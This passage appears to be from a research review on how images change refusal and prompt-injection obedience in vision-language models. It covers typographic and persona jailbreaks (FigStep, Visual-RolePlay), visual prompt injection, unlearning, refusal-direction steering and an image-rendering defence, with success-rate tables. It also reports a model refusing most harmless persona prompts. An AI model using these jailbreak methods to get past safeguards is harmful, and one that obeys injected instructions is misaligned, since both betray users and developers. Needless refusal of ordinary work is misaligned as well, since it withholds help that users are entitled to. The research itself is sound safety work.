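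Commercial services may apply hidden filters to images, which could also produce extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 3 12B through a commercial host and on their own server, and its refusal rates differed by at most three points. But the canvas raised this model's refusals by only seven points, so the comparison is weak evidence about a filter that matters only when the effect is large. Qwen3-VL-8B provides stronger evidence because its refusals rose by about 30 points on the researchers' own server, with no company's filter involved. They had picked this model from a scan of five open models because its effect was large, but they measured the rise in three separate runs and got 32, 28 and 29 points.

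More caution might still be sensible when there is an image, since users may attach images more often in risky situations. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether this happens, but they argue that a sensible precaution would not depend on the colour of an empty canvas. This is a good reason to think that the extra caution is poorly calibrated, though a model could still have learned a real connection between images and risk.

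### Models that become less careful

By contrast, the canvas raised Pixtral 12B's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 48% in plain text to 81%. With the canvas, 37 responses switched from harmless to harmful and 4 switched the other way. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose from 37% to 76%, with 39 responses becoming harmful and none becoming harmless. When Zhang and colleagues read some of the replies, they found that the canvas had removed warnings about illegality that came before the answer in the text-only version. Some of the increase may therefore reflect fewer warnings and caveats rather than fewer outright refusals.

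LLaVA-1.5-7B is also one of the two models in which Zou and colleagues measured the shift towards the harmless side, so the two studies agree about that model. A shift in that direction cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-VL-8B refuses more. Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, but they could test whether the shift reverses in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reacted and Qwen3-VL-8B reacted strongly, so the contrast is not simply between commercial and open models. The effect also did not grow steadily across generations. In three successive Qwen models of similar size, the canvas raised refusals of borderline requests by 8, 1 and 28 points, in order of release. The oldest already refused 72% of these requests in plain text, which left less room for a rise. Safety training on images might have taught the newest model to associate images with danger, but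 changes to its image encoder or pretraining data could also explain the larger rise.

The form of the request matters even within one model. Qwen3-VL-8B gave so few harmful answers in plain text that the canvas could hardly reduce them, so Zhang and colleagues tried a more difficult set of harmful requests. The canvas cut attack success from 17% to 7% when these requests were plainly worded. When they were disguised as computer code, the canvas appeared to raise attack success from 63% to 73%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. An image that makes a model more careful about ordinary requests may not protect it against a jailbreak.

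### Whether safety learned on text carries over

A blank image leaves the whole request in the text, where refusal training is strongest. Results can be very different when the image contains the request. Azulay and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 40.9% of requests encoded in images but 10.7% of those encoded in text, with five tries for each. This is good evidence of a gap between text and images in one model, but some refusal behaviour may still carry over from text to images. Training a model on text alone and testing it on images would show whether it does.

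Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, did this with two LLaVA models. They used a method called unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain answers. They changed only the language model and left the vision encoder and projector as they were. Training minimised the sum

−0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is low when the model assigns a high probability to a harmful answer, so training with a minus sign on this term makes such answers less probable. L_refuse is low when the model assigns a high probability to a refusal, and L_keep is low when the model's answers to harmless prompts stay close to those of the original model.

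The training contained no images, but it greatly reduced the success of attacks that combined images with text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a safety classifier rated 75.7% of answers to one set of attacks as harmful before the training and 7.5% afterwards. On a second set, the rate fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. The researchers had expected this to work because the language model processes information from every kind of input before it produces an answer.

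Unlearning with images and text together did worse than unlearning with text alone, leaving rates of 28.5% and 21.0%. However, those training images were all of one narrow type. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of images brought the rates down to 7.9% and 6.8%. The experiment shows that unlearning with text alone can lower these rates considerably, but it is weak evidence that images add nothing.

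In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning on text carries over to images, and the reverse. They used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three older models that connect images to the language model in different ways. After unlearning on text, all three answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests written in images. After unlearning on images, LLaVA still failed to refuse 40.3% of a set of text prompts, IDEFICS 31.9% and InstructBLIP 3.1%.

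Safety therefore carried over better from text to images than from images to text, the opposite of what the common claim suggests. But the two tests were not equally difficult. The text prompts included academic and indirect questions on dangerous subjects, some of which a careful model could reasonably answer. A safety classifier judged only 13.9% of LLaVA's answers to them unsafe.

Balaji and colleagues also varied which part of the model they trained on the images. The effect transferred to text prompts when they trained the language model, but not when they trained only the vision encoder or only the connector. In LLaVA, unlearning on text cut the rate at which the model answered harmful images from 86% to 1%, while hardly changing its internal representations of those images. The training seems to have mostly changed how the model used those representations.

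The protection was fragile. The researchers made 90 new images of harmful text in eleven styles, and the models that had unlearned on text failed to refuse 58% to 69% of them. The safety classifier rated only 16% to 39% of the answers as unsafe. The true rate of unsafe answers is uncertain, because the non-refusals include incoherent replies and the classifier misses many harmful ones. In a small hand-labelled sample, it missed 74% of the unsafe answers from models after unlearning. The new images also varied the wording, with some requests obfuscated or in other languages, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the use of images.

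Both studies used special training on models that are now old. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for transfer in newer models without retraining them. They calculated a refusal direction from text alone by taking the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average for harmless prompts that it accepted. They then asked five models to describe safe and unsafe images, and strengthened the activations along this direction when an image appeared unsafe.

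The intervention raised the share of unsafe images the models refused to describe from 0.2–22.9% to 43.3–78.5%. With it, they also refused to describe 0.6–10.3% of safe images. The method also worked on harmful instructions paired with images, which test whether a model will help someone do harm rather than describe a disturbing picture. Qwen3-VL 8B's refusals of these instructions rose from 62.0% to 98.3%. In one model, Qwen3.5, the intervention had the side effect of lowering accuracy on a general test of questions about images from 50.8% to 38.2%.

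These results rule out the claim that safety learned on text does not carry over to images at all. A model can learn a refusal mechanism from text that also works on images, but many harmful images fail to activate it. How well the mechanism carries over can depend on the style of the image.

### Presence and meaning

D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe images produced activations in Gemma 3 that pointed towards refusal. Strengthening that direction therefore made the model refuse harmless images too, a problem they had to solve before their method worked. The activations seem to have shifted in the opposite direction from those Zou and colleagues studied in LLaVA, although the two groups measured different things. Without the intervention, Gemma described almost every safe image, so the shift alone was not enough to make it refuse.

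The solution was to show each model images of plain random colours, average the resulting activations, and subtract this average from the activation for any other image. Safe and unsafe images then separated along the refusal direction. Some models needed this step. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images instead of 7.3%.

A plain coloured image is almost a blank canvas, so the average over such images estimates the effect of having any image present. The remainder is closer to the effect of what the particular image means. This is only an approximation, because the two effects may not simply add up inside a model, and Zhang and colleagues found that even the colour of a blank canvas can matter.

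The claim that images weaken refusal can therefore mean two things. The first is that a model refuses less often when an image is present. This is true of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral 12B but false of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several others, and an image makes little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second is that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request when a picture conveys the harmful part than when text does. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this, and the unlearning experiments show that training on text can narrow the gap in refusal between pictures and text.

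The effect of having an image can also be mistaken for the effect of its content. A model that becomes more cautious whenever it receives an image may refuse a harmful picture without recognising the harm in it, and a comparison with plain text would then make it look better at understanding pictures than it is. With a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same comparison may overstate how much a carefully designed picture contributes to an attack, because much of the attack's success may come from the mere presence of an image. To measure what a picture's content adds, an experimenter needs to compare it with the same request in text beside a blank canvas. A comparison with text alone, such as the one Ma and colleagues made for pictured characters, combines the two effects.

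## Words inside images: reading, obeying and refusing

A picture of a character often contains writing, such as a name, a caption or the harmful request itself. Some jailbreak studies have found that models give more harmful answers when the request is in an image, but studies of prompt injection have found that models are less likely to obey an instruction in an image than the same instruction in text. Both findings can be true, because a model may read an instruction without acting on it, and being less likely to obey doesn't necessarily make it more likely to refuse.

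### From mislabelled objects to harmful requests

The earliest attacks of this kind contained no instructions. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can classify a picture by finding the best-fitting label. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units inside CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. One unit responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows another example, an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note stuck to it. OpenAI's own summary, *Multimodal neurons*, called these typographic attacks and noted that they need only pen and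 paper.

Misleading labels still work on many later models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such labels reduced accuracy by 26% on average. In these cases the model treats the writing as evidence of what the picture shows. Models that follow instructions can also treat the writing as a command. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against typographic attacks, lists FigStep among the attacks that exploit this.

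In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) moved the harmful part of a request into an image of text and left a harmless-looking instruction in the typed prompt. They tried 500 harmful questions on six open models, with five tries per question, and counted a success if any try produced a harmful answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the questions were typed.

Moving a question into an image did not reliably raise the attack's success rate. Gong and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of 50 questions, putting each original question in an image and typing a request to answer it. Compared with typing the question, this lowered the success rate from 32% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 10% to 4% on CogVLM, but raised it from 18% to 26% on MiniGPT-4. The full attack succeeded on 92%, 82% and 90% respectively. When the researchers typed all the words of the full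 attack instead, the rates were 60%, 0% and 30%. The image therefore contributed, but only together with suitable wording and a typed instruction. CogVLM's 0% is hard to interpret because the model often misunderstood questions that came without an image.

Some newer models are harder to jailbreak with plain writing in an image than with typed text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent models 1,000 existing jailbreak prompts, each once as typed text and again as a typographic image with a short typed instruction pointing to it. They tried twelve font sizes and switched off the hosting service's extra safety filters for the commercial models. The table shows the attack success rate for text and for the most successful font size.

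| Model | Text | Typographic image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

About a quarter of the prompts came from an attack that searches automatically for a string of characters that jailbreaks the model. These strings may stop working as images for reasons unrelated to safety, and their success rate against GPT-4o fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images. But success rates also fell for jailbreaks in ordinary language, from 10.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% on Claude. Legibility does not explain the gap either. Attacks in the smallest font mostly failed, but success levelled off at 10 to 12 pixels and stayed below the text rate at every larger size.

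Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test text paired with a blank image. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came after Sonnet 4.5, became much more cautious when given a blank image, so part of Claude's drop may come from the presence of an image.

### Reading an instruction without obeying it

In a jailbreak, the typed text and the image work together, but in a visual prompt injection, a third party's instruction in the image conflicts with the user's request. Gong and colleagues call this conflict a "power struggle". The injection succeeds only if the model can read the instruction, treats it as a command, and follows it over the user's request.

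In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) added a written instruction to a picture of a tiger, telling models to ignore the animal and give a greeting, then asked several models what the picture showed. Every model could report the writing when asked about it, but only the larger ones (a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models) obeyed it. Zhu attributes this to larger models' greater ability to follow instructions. The test shows that a model can read a command without carrying it out, but one picture is little evidence for a trend with size.

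Current models often ignore such commands. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports that agents, models that act on a user's behalf, routinely ignored plain instructions in a scene and followed the user's text instead. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried to make models call a software tool while answering a question about a document. Instructions in plain language succeeded in 9% of cases on GPT-5.5, 0% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

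A persistent attacker can do much better. With no defence in place, an attack that automatically refined the writing succeeded in 47% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack could query the model up to 1,600 times per case, so these rates show what an attacker can eventually achieve, not what happens when a model reads an ordinary sign or note.

### Two instructions that cannot both be followed

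A failed injection does not show that the image caused the failure, since the model might have ignored the same instruction in text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues therefore compared text and images directly in *Render Before Reading* (2026). They wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions in which obeying one meant disobeying the other. One pair asked for a sentence about a cat or a dog, and another for an answer in French or German. Other pairs concerned single-word replies or capital letters.

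The researchers first gave six models one instruction at a time, either in text or in an image. The models followed nearly all the instructions in both forms, so they could read and act on instructions in images. The researchers then gave each model both instructions of a pair at once, one as text and one in an image. They swapped which instruction was in the image and which came first, and ran every arrangement five times, for 420 queries per model. There was no system prompt, and the two instructions had the same framing.

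All six models favoured the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the text as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 was about 300 times as likely. With 420 queries, that ratio means Kimi followed the image about once, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the preference is very strong. Some replies followed neither instruction.

The test is useful because it doesn't involve refusal. A sentence about a cat is as safe as one about a dog, so the difference must come from how strongly instructions in each form affect the model's output.

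### Rendering untrusted text as an image

Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. It converts untrusted text, such as an email or web page, into a typographic image before the model receives it. The system prompt and the user's request remain text. The model can still read the email, but it should be less likely to follow a command hidden in it.

The tests covered ten models and two sets of tasks. In DirectInject, a user asks questions about a document that also contains an instruction to use an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money or book a flight. An attack succeeds if the model calls that tool. In AgentDojo, the model carries out longer tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and the hidden instruction is in the output of a tool. An attack succeeds only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal, and a case counts as a success if any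 of seven attack templates works. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with the untrusted content as text and then as an image.

| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0.0 | 14.6 → 0.0 |
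| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 |

Attacks were never more successful when their text was rendered as an image, but Qwen, Grok and the two Gemini models remained quite vulnerable. Misreading explains little of the drop in success. A model that obeys but gets one digit of an account number wrong misses the attacker's exact goal, so the researchers also counted incorrect attempts on AgentDojo, which raised the success rates for images by at most 6.2 points.

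A fixed attack written for text might also fail in an image only because nobody has adapted it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used two automated methods that could optimise attacks for images, and hired seven experts who spent 144 hours looking for successful ones. They counted a banking task as compromised if any attack from these three approaches worked. Rendering untrusted content as an image instead of text cut the share of compromised tasks from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 77.8% to 40.0% for Kimi-K2.6. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell only from 100% to 97.8%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already below 20% with text and fell by about two points, or roughly one task each.

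Rendering also did better than text-filtering defences against three separately chosen attack templates. It reduced attack success on DirectInject to 3.6% on each of three models, while the best filter left it between 12.5% and 32.1%. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to each defence, so the comparison may overstate how well any of the defences would hold up.

The defence lowers performance most on tasks that require exact characters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6. To edit a file, the model has to quote the existing code exactly, and the share of Haiku's edits that failed because it misquoted the code rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Scores on customer-service tasks fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. Images also take up more of the input than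 the text they replace, which raised the price of a task by about 26% to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues state that rendering offers no protection against image-based attacks. If the untrusted content is a screenshot or a scanned letter, the hidden instruction is already in an image and there is nothing to convert. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. Its 47% success rate on GPT-5.5 is consistent with the much lower rates for rendered text, because the attacker had a different task and controlled the image. They also placed the image in the user's message. They expect the attack to be less effective if the image arrives as tool output, since developers train models to give tool outputs less authority, but they did not test this.

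### Where the preference for text comes from

Zhang and colleagues think the preference comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to follow instructions. In this training, the instructions are nearly all text, while images mostly appear as things to describe or answer questions about. A model could therefore learn to obey typed commands but treat images only as things to look at.

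To test this, they compared four open models before and after instruction tuning. In all four, tuning increased obedience to text more than to images. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the success rate of injected instructions from 2.4% to 69.0% when they were presented as text, and from 0% to 4.8% when they were presented as images. In InternVL3.5-1B, the text rate rose from 14.3% to 90.5%, while the image rate stayed at zero.

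The researchers say the gap is largely absent in base models. This fits Qwen3.5-9B but not InternVL3.5-38B, whose base model already carried out 50.0% of injected instructions in text and 2.4% in images. The other base models rarely carried out injected instructions in either form, which left little room for a gap. As the researchers acknowledge in the appendix, the comparison supports the view that instruction tuning widens the gap, but not that the gap depends on it.

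Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues turned 12,379 harmless instructions into images and trained three open models to follow them. The training contained no attacks, yet the models then followed injected instructions in images 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The gap seems to shrink when models learn that images can contain instructions. However, the researchers did not train comparison models on the same instructions as text, or measure how often the trained models followed injected text, so some of the increase could reflect a greater tendency to follow instructions of any kind.

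The preference also appears in audio models. Converting the untrusted text into speech reduced attack success from 27.3% to 1.3% on one model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on another. These results fit better with an explanation based on what instruction tuning covers than with one based on how models process pictures.

Some developers may also be teaching this preference on purpose. A model trained on OpenAI's rule that images have no authority by default would favour text in the conflict test. The experiments on open models show that ordinary training can affect the gap, but not how much of the gap in GPT-5.5 or Claude is deliberate.

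The preference may shrink either way, because developers increasingly train agents to operate computers by looking at the screen. Zhang and colleagues expect this training to make models more willing to take instructions from images.

### Why images can weaken obedience and refusal together

In tests by Azulay and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers far more often when requests were encoded in images than when they were encoded in text. In the prompt injection experiments, however, the same model tended to follow typed instructions over instructions written in images, and it was less likely to obey an injected command when the command was rendered as an image. Together, these results suggest that images don't simply make Haiku more or less safe.

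Zhang and colleagues resolve this by treating refusal of harmful content and obedience to instructions as separate behaviours, both of them weaker for images. A simple formula makes the argument easier to follow:

success = c × o × (1 − r)

c is the chance that the model reads the instruction correctly, o is the chance that it then treats it as something to do, and r is the chance that it refuses at that point. The formula is a simplification, since a model may not take these steps in order.

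As an invented example, suppose a model reads everything correctly, so c is 1. For harmful requests, let o and r both be 0.9 in text, and let o be 0.3 and r be 0.5 in images. A harmful request then succeeds 9% of the time as text (0.9 × 0.1) and 15% of the time as an image (0.3 × 0.5). A hidden command to book a flight gives the model nothing harmful to refuse, so r is 0 and the command succeeds 90% of the time as text and 30% as an image. In this example, the lower values of o and r for images make the jailbreak more successful and the injection less successful.

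If the user types an instruction to carry out whatever the image asks, the model no longer has to decide for itself whether to obey the image. If this restores o to 0.9 while r stays at 0.5, the harmful request succeeds 45% of the time. The typed instruction removes the protection that weak obedience provided, while refusal remains weak.

The FigStep results partly fit this account. Without typed text, the image succeeded on 4% of the questions with LLaVA-1.5, 34% with MiniGPT-4 and 0% with CogVLM, compared with 82% to 92% for the full attack. But a typed request to answer a question in the image also gave the model permission to act on it, and this version mostly failed. Gong and colleagues suggest that a request for a direct answer is more likely to trigger the model's safety training than a request to complete something. If so, refusal depends on how the typed text describes the task as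 well as on where the harmful words are. The models may also have misunderstood some of the questions, and a success rate counts misunderstandings and refusals alike as failures.

The results on newer models are harder to reconcile with the idea that both behaviours are always weaker for images. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the typed text pointed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the image, yet the jailbreaks succeeded less often than they did as text. A jailbreak prompt consists largely of instructions meant to overcome refusal, and models may follow these less when they are in an image, even if the user has pointed to it. Or these models may refuse more readily when there is an image, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with a blank canvas. Either effect would lower the success rate, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

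The evidence that obedience and refusal are separate is therefore fairly strong, since the conflict test measures obedience without measuring refusal, and in Haiku the two have opposite effects on safety. In that test, obedience was weaker for images in every model Zhang and colleagues tested. Whether refusal is also weaker depends on the model and the form of the request.

### When typed text points to a persona in an image

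Suppose the picture of the swindler has a name and a short biography written on it, and the user types an instruction to speak as this character. Models are most inclined to obey instructions given as text, and here the image only has to identify the character. The typed instruction and the image do not conflict, so the model's preference for text gives no protection and may even help the attack.

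The prediction changes if the instruction to play the character, or the harmful request, is in the image instead of the text. The table shows what the two-part account implies for a model that refuses less reliably when a request is in an image.

| Instruction to play the character | Harmful request | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | Typed | The model plays the character. Refusal weakens about as much as it would with the same persona in text. |
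| Typed, with an instruction to answer the image | In the image | The model plays the character and acts on the request. Refusal is weakest here, because the persona and the image both reduce it. |
| In the image | Typed | The model mostly remains its default assistant and refuses about as often as usual. |
| In the image | In the image | The model is more likely to describe the picture than to act on it. |

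If a model becomes more cautious whenever it receives an image, all four combinations should produce fewer harmful answers than the table suggests. The comparison between them should still hold if the extra caution is about the same in each.

The account also implies that moving a whole role-play prompt into an image should weaken it more than moving only the description of the character. In the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, the instructions about the task and the answer's format mattered more than the persona. Those instructions are commands, so they should have less effect in an image. The description should lose less of its effect, because the model only has to read it and use it as it would any other fact in a picture.

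However, a description can sometimes work like a command. For example, a biography in an image might describe the character as never turning down a question. This would have little authority as an instruction, but once the user has asked for the character, it becomes a fact about how that character behaves. If models play a character by predicting what it would say, as Marks and colleagues propose, the description could make refusal less likely. Training a model to ignore commands in images would not remove this effect, because the model would be following the user's typed instruction and only reading the image for information about the character.

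A persona in an image should have much less influence when the text already assigns a different one. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a bank's customer-service assistant and a customer uploads a picture with a written instruction to become a pirate, the conflict resembles the one between the cat and the dog, and the model should usually remain the assistant. But if the customer also types a request to speak as the pirate, both competing instructions are in the text, so the preference for text over images no longer helps. The outcome then depends on how well the model prioritizes the system prompt over the user.

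Pictionary would not prevent such a jailbreak either, because the attacker is the user, whose words it leaves as text for the model to obey. Converting the user's message into an image as well would make the model less likely to follow ordinary requests, and in some models it could also make refusals of harmful requests less reliable.

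## What happens when the character is in the picture

The predictions about typed text that refers to a character in an image assume that a model can adopt a character from a picture, but most research on personas describes them in text. If models largely ignore portraits, a rise in harmful answers when a portrait is attached must have another cause, such as the writing in the image or the typed instructions.

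### Whether models adopt a pictured persona

In *A Thousand Words or An Image*, Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025) tested this with harmless characters. They invented 40 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and a home city, such as a 35-year-old male chef from Paris. Each person came in four versions: a detailed text description, a portrait in a fitting setting, the portrait with a typed line stating the four facts, and the portrait with the same line written in the image.

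Five models answered 60 questions as each person. Half the questions were directly about the person's age, home or job, for example which films were popular when they were a teenager. The other half described a situation, such as choosing the music for a school reunion. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then graded the answers on a five-point scale. One of their four criteria was persona consistency, which measures how well an answer fits the facts about the person and whether it avoids revealing that the speaker is an AI. The table gives the average of the two judges' persona consistency scores.

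| Model | Portrait | Portrait, facts typed | Detailed text | Portrait, facts written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.44 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 3.58 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.77 | 2.33 | 2.38 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1.90 | 2.16 | 2.79 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.08 | 1.63 | 2.99 | 1.43 |

A portrait alone had some effect. GPT-4o was somewhat less consistent when given a portrait than when given text, GPT-4o mini was about equally consistent with either, and Pixtral was more consistent with the portrait. The two Llama models did much better with text.

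Three of the five models scored highest when the facts were written in the image. This is weak evidence that pictures convey a persona better than text does. A model had written the detailed text by looking at the portrait, so the text may have left out the exact age or city. The judges checked the answers against the original four facts, which gave an advantage to the versions that stated those facts outright.

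The two versions that contained the same line of facts make a fairer comparison. GPT-4o scored 3.91 when the line was in the image and 3.20 when it was typed, and only Llama 3.2 90B did better with the typed line. This is consistent with the finding that models prefer to obey typed instructions, because the line describes a person and isn't a command. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to pay particular attention to writing in images.

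The judges also rated whether the character took the expected actions, and the same three models again scored highest when the facts were written in the image. Text personas did best on style and when a judge compared the answers directly. GPT-4o's answers scored 2.07 for speaking in a way that suited the persona when it was given in text, and between 1.51 and 1.61 in the three versions with a portrait. When GPT-4o judged which of the four answers was best, it chose the one based on text at least 94% of the time for each of the four models compared. But GPT-4o's own answers contained 186 different words on average with a text persona and 141 with the facts written in the image, so this judge may have preferred richer or longer answers.

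Human raters also scored GPT-4o's answers higher with the text persona (3.25 on average) than with the facts written in the image (2.84). There were only nine raters, who graded ten answers each, and individual ratings varied by about a point, so the difference could be due to chance.

Llama 3.2 90B's low scores with portraits came instead from refusals. It refused 76.7% of the prompts with a pictured persona, although the characters were people like nurses, bakers and librarians. Broomfield and colleagues attribute this to overgeneralised safety training against persona jailbreaks, but caution about identifying people from photographs might also produce these refusals. Picturing the character made this model refuse more, so it would hinder a jailbreak.

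Newer studies of personas and images describe the character in text. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Lens of Character*, gave models a written character profile and a picture of a scene to discuss. For the same picture and question, a model drew on nearly the same visual details whichever character it was playing. The researchers argue that the amount of visual detail overwhelms the character's traits. If so, a detailed picture might convey a persona but also weaken it.

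In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave 14 models written personas, such as a person with low vision. The models could estimate how blur affects people, but describing blurred vision did not change how well any of them recognised what was in a photo, although blurring the photo itself did. A persona evidently changes what a model says more than how it processes an image. Neither study measured refusals. The comparison by Broomfield and colleagues, which used models from 2024, still seems to be the only direct test of whether models adopt a persona from a picture.

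### The first jailbreak with a pictured character

In 2024, Ma and colleagues introduced jailbreaks that use a pictured persona. Their method, Visual-RolePlay, combines a portrait of a disreputable character, a short written description and the harmful request in one image, while the typed text asks the model to answer as that character.

They tested four open models on 400 requests from RedTeam-2K, a collection of harmful questions. They also tested these models and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision on about 320 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to check the answers for harm, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to check whether each answer attempted to fulfil the request.

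The study had three useful baselines: the request in plain text, the request as a typographic image, and, as a text-persona control, the request typed with a description of the same character. The researchers attached a blank image in both text conditions, which was a sensible precaution given how much a blank image alone changed refusals in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The 7.75% for LLaVA-v1.6 in plain text therefore already includes any effect of attaching an image.

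The table shows attack success rates as percentages. The last column is the rate for the image persona minus the rate for the text persona, in percentage points.

| Test set and model | Plain text | Typographic image | Text persona | Image persona | Image minus text persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RedTeam-2K** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7.75 | 6.50 | 24.75 | 38.00 | +13.25 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.00 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 29.50 | +27.00 |
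| OmniLMM-12B | 19.00 | 13.00 | 28.25 | 28.50 | +0.25 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 27.50 | 28.25 | +0.75 |
| **HarmBench** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 11.67 | 5.36 | 39.43 | 41.64 | +2.21 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.89 | 8.20 | 10.07 | 30.28 | +20.21 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 30.60 | 13.25 | 27.44 | 31.55 | +4.11 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 11.36 | 22.08 | 37.54 | 34.38 | −3.16 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 6.62 | 14.51 | 27.13 | 37.85 | +10.72 |

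The image persona succeeded more often than the bare typographic image in every row, by 12 to 36 points. It also beat plain text in every row, though by less than a point for OmniLMM on HarmBench. But both role-play conditions included typed instructions about how to answer, and in the text experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, such instructions mattered more than the persona. The comparison with the text persona is therefore the most informative, because it keeps the character and shows what the image adds.

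### What remains after subtracting the text persona

On average, the image persona scored 10.3 points higher than the text persona on RedTeam-2K and 6.8 points higher on HarmBench. Qwen-VL-Chat accounts for more than half of the total difference on each benchmark. Without it, the average differences fall to 4.8 and 3.5 points.

Qwen's difference is large because the text persona worked unusually poorly on it. Its success rates with the image persona were about 30%, similar to those of the other models, but with the text persona it gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of the RedTeam-2K requests, half the rate for plain requests. The success rate does not show whether the model refused the role, failed to understand the prompt or gave irrelevant answers. In the other three open models, typing the character's description produced most of the effect.

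Many of the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. On RedTeam-2K, OmniLMM's difference is one request out of 400 and InternVL's is three. If the two conditions were independent samples, random variation could easily produce differences of about 6 points on RedTeam-2K and 7 on HarmBench. The margins are probably somewhat smaller because both conditions used the same requests. Four of the nine differences exceed these rough margins: both of Qwen's, LLaVA's on RedTeam-2K and Gemini's on HarmBench. LLaVA's advantage nearly disappears on HarmBench.

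The difference between the image condition and the text control also reflects more than the effect of a pictured character. The harmful request was typed in the text control, but in the image condition it was written in the picture. The image condition therefore moved both the description and the request into the image, and added a portrait.

The first two baselines offer a way to estimate the effect of moving the request, since they present it in text and in an image without a character. Removing that effect gives

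adjusted difference = (image persona − typographic image) − (text persona − plain text)

For Gemini, this difference is (37.85 − 14.51) − (27.13 − 6.62), or 2.8 points instead of 10.7. On HarmBench, OmniLMM's difference rises from 4.1 to 21.5 points and InternVL's falls from −3.2 to −13.9. The average differences hardly change. They are 11.1 points on RedTeam-2K and 6.6 on HarmBench.

The adjustment assumes that moving the request into an image has the same effect with or without a character. That is doubtful, because in the FigStep experiments, the effect of putting a question in an image depended heavily on the typed text beside it. The estimate for any single model depends too much on this assumption to be reliable. The average advantage of the image persona is less sensitive to it, but is modest and depends heavily on Qwen.

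### Which part of the picture carries the character

Ma and colleagues also removed the portrait or the description, or replaced one of them with a harmless version, but always kept the harmful request in the image. The table shows the attack success rates on RedTeam-2K as percentages.

| Model | Complete image | No portrait | Harmless portrait | No description | Harmless description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
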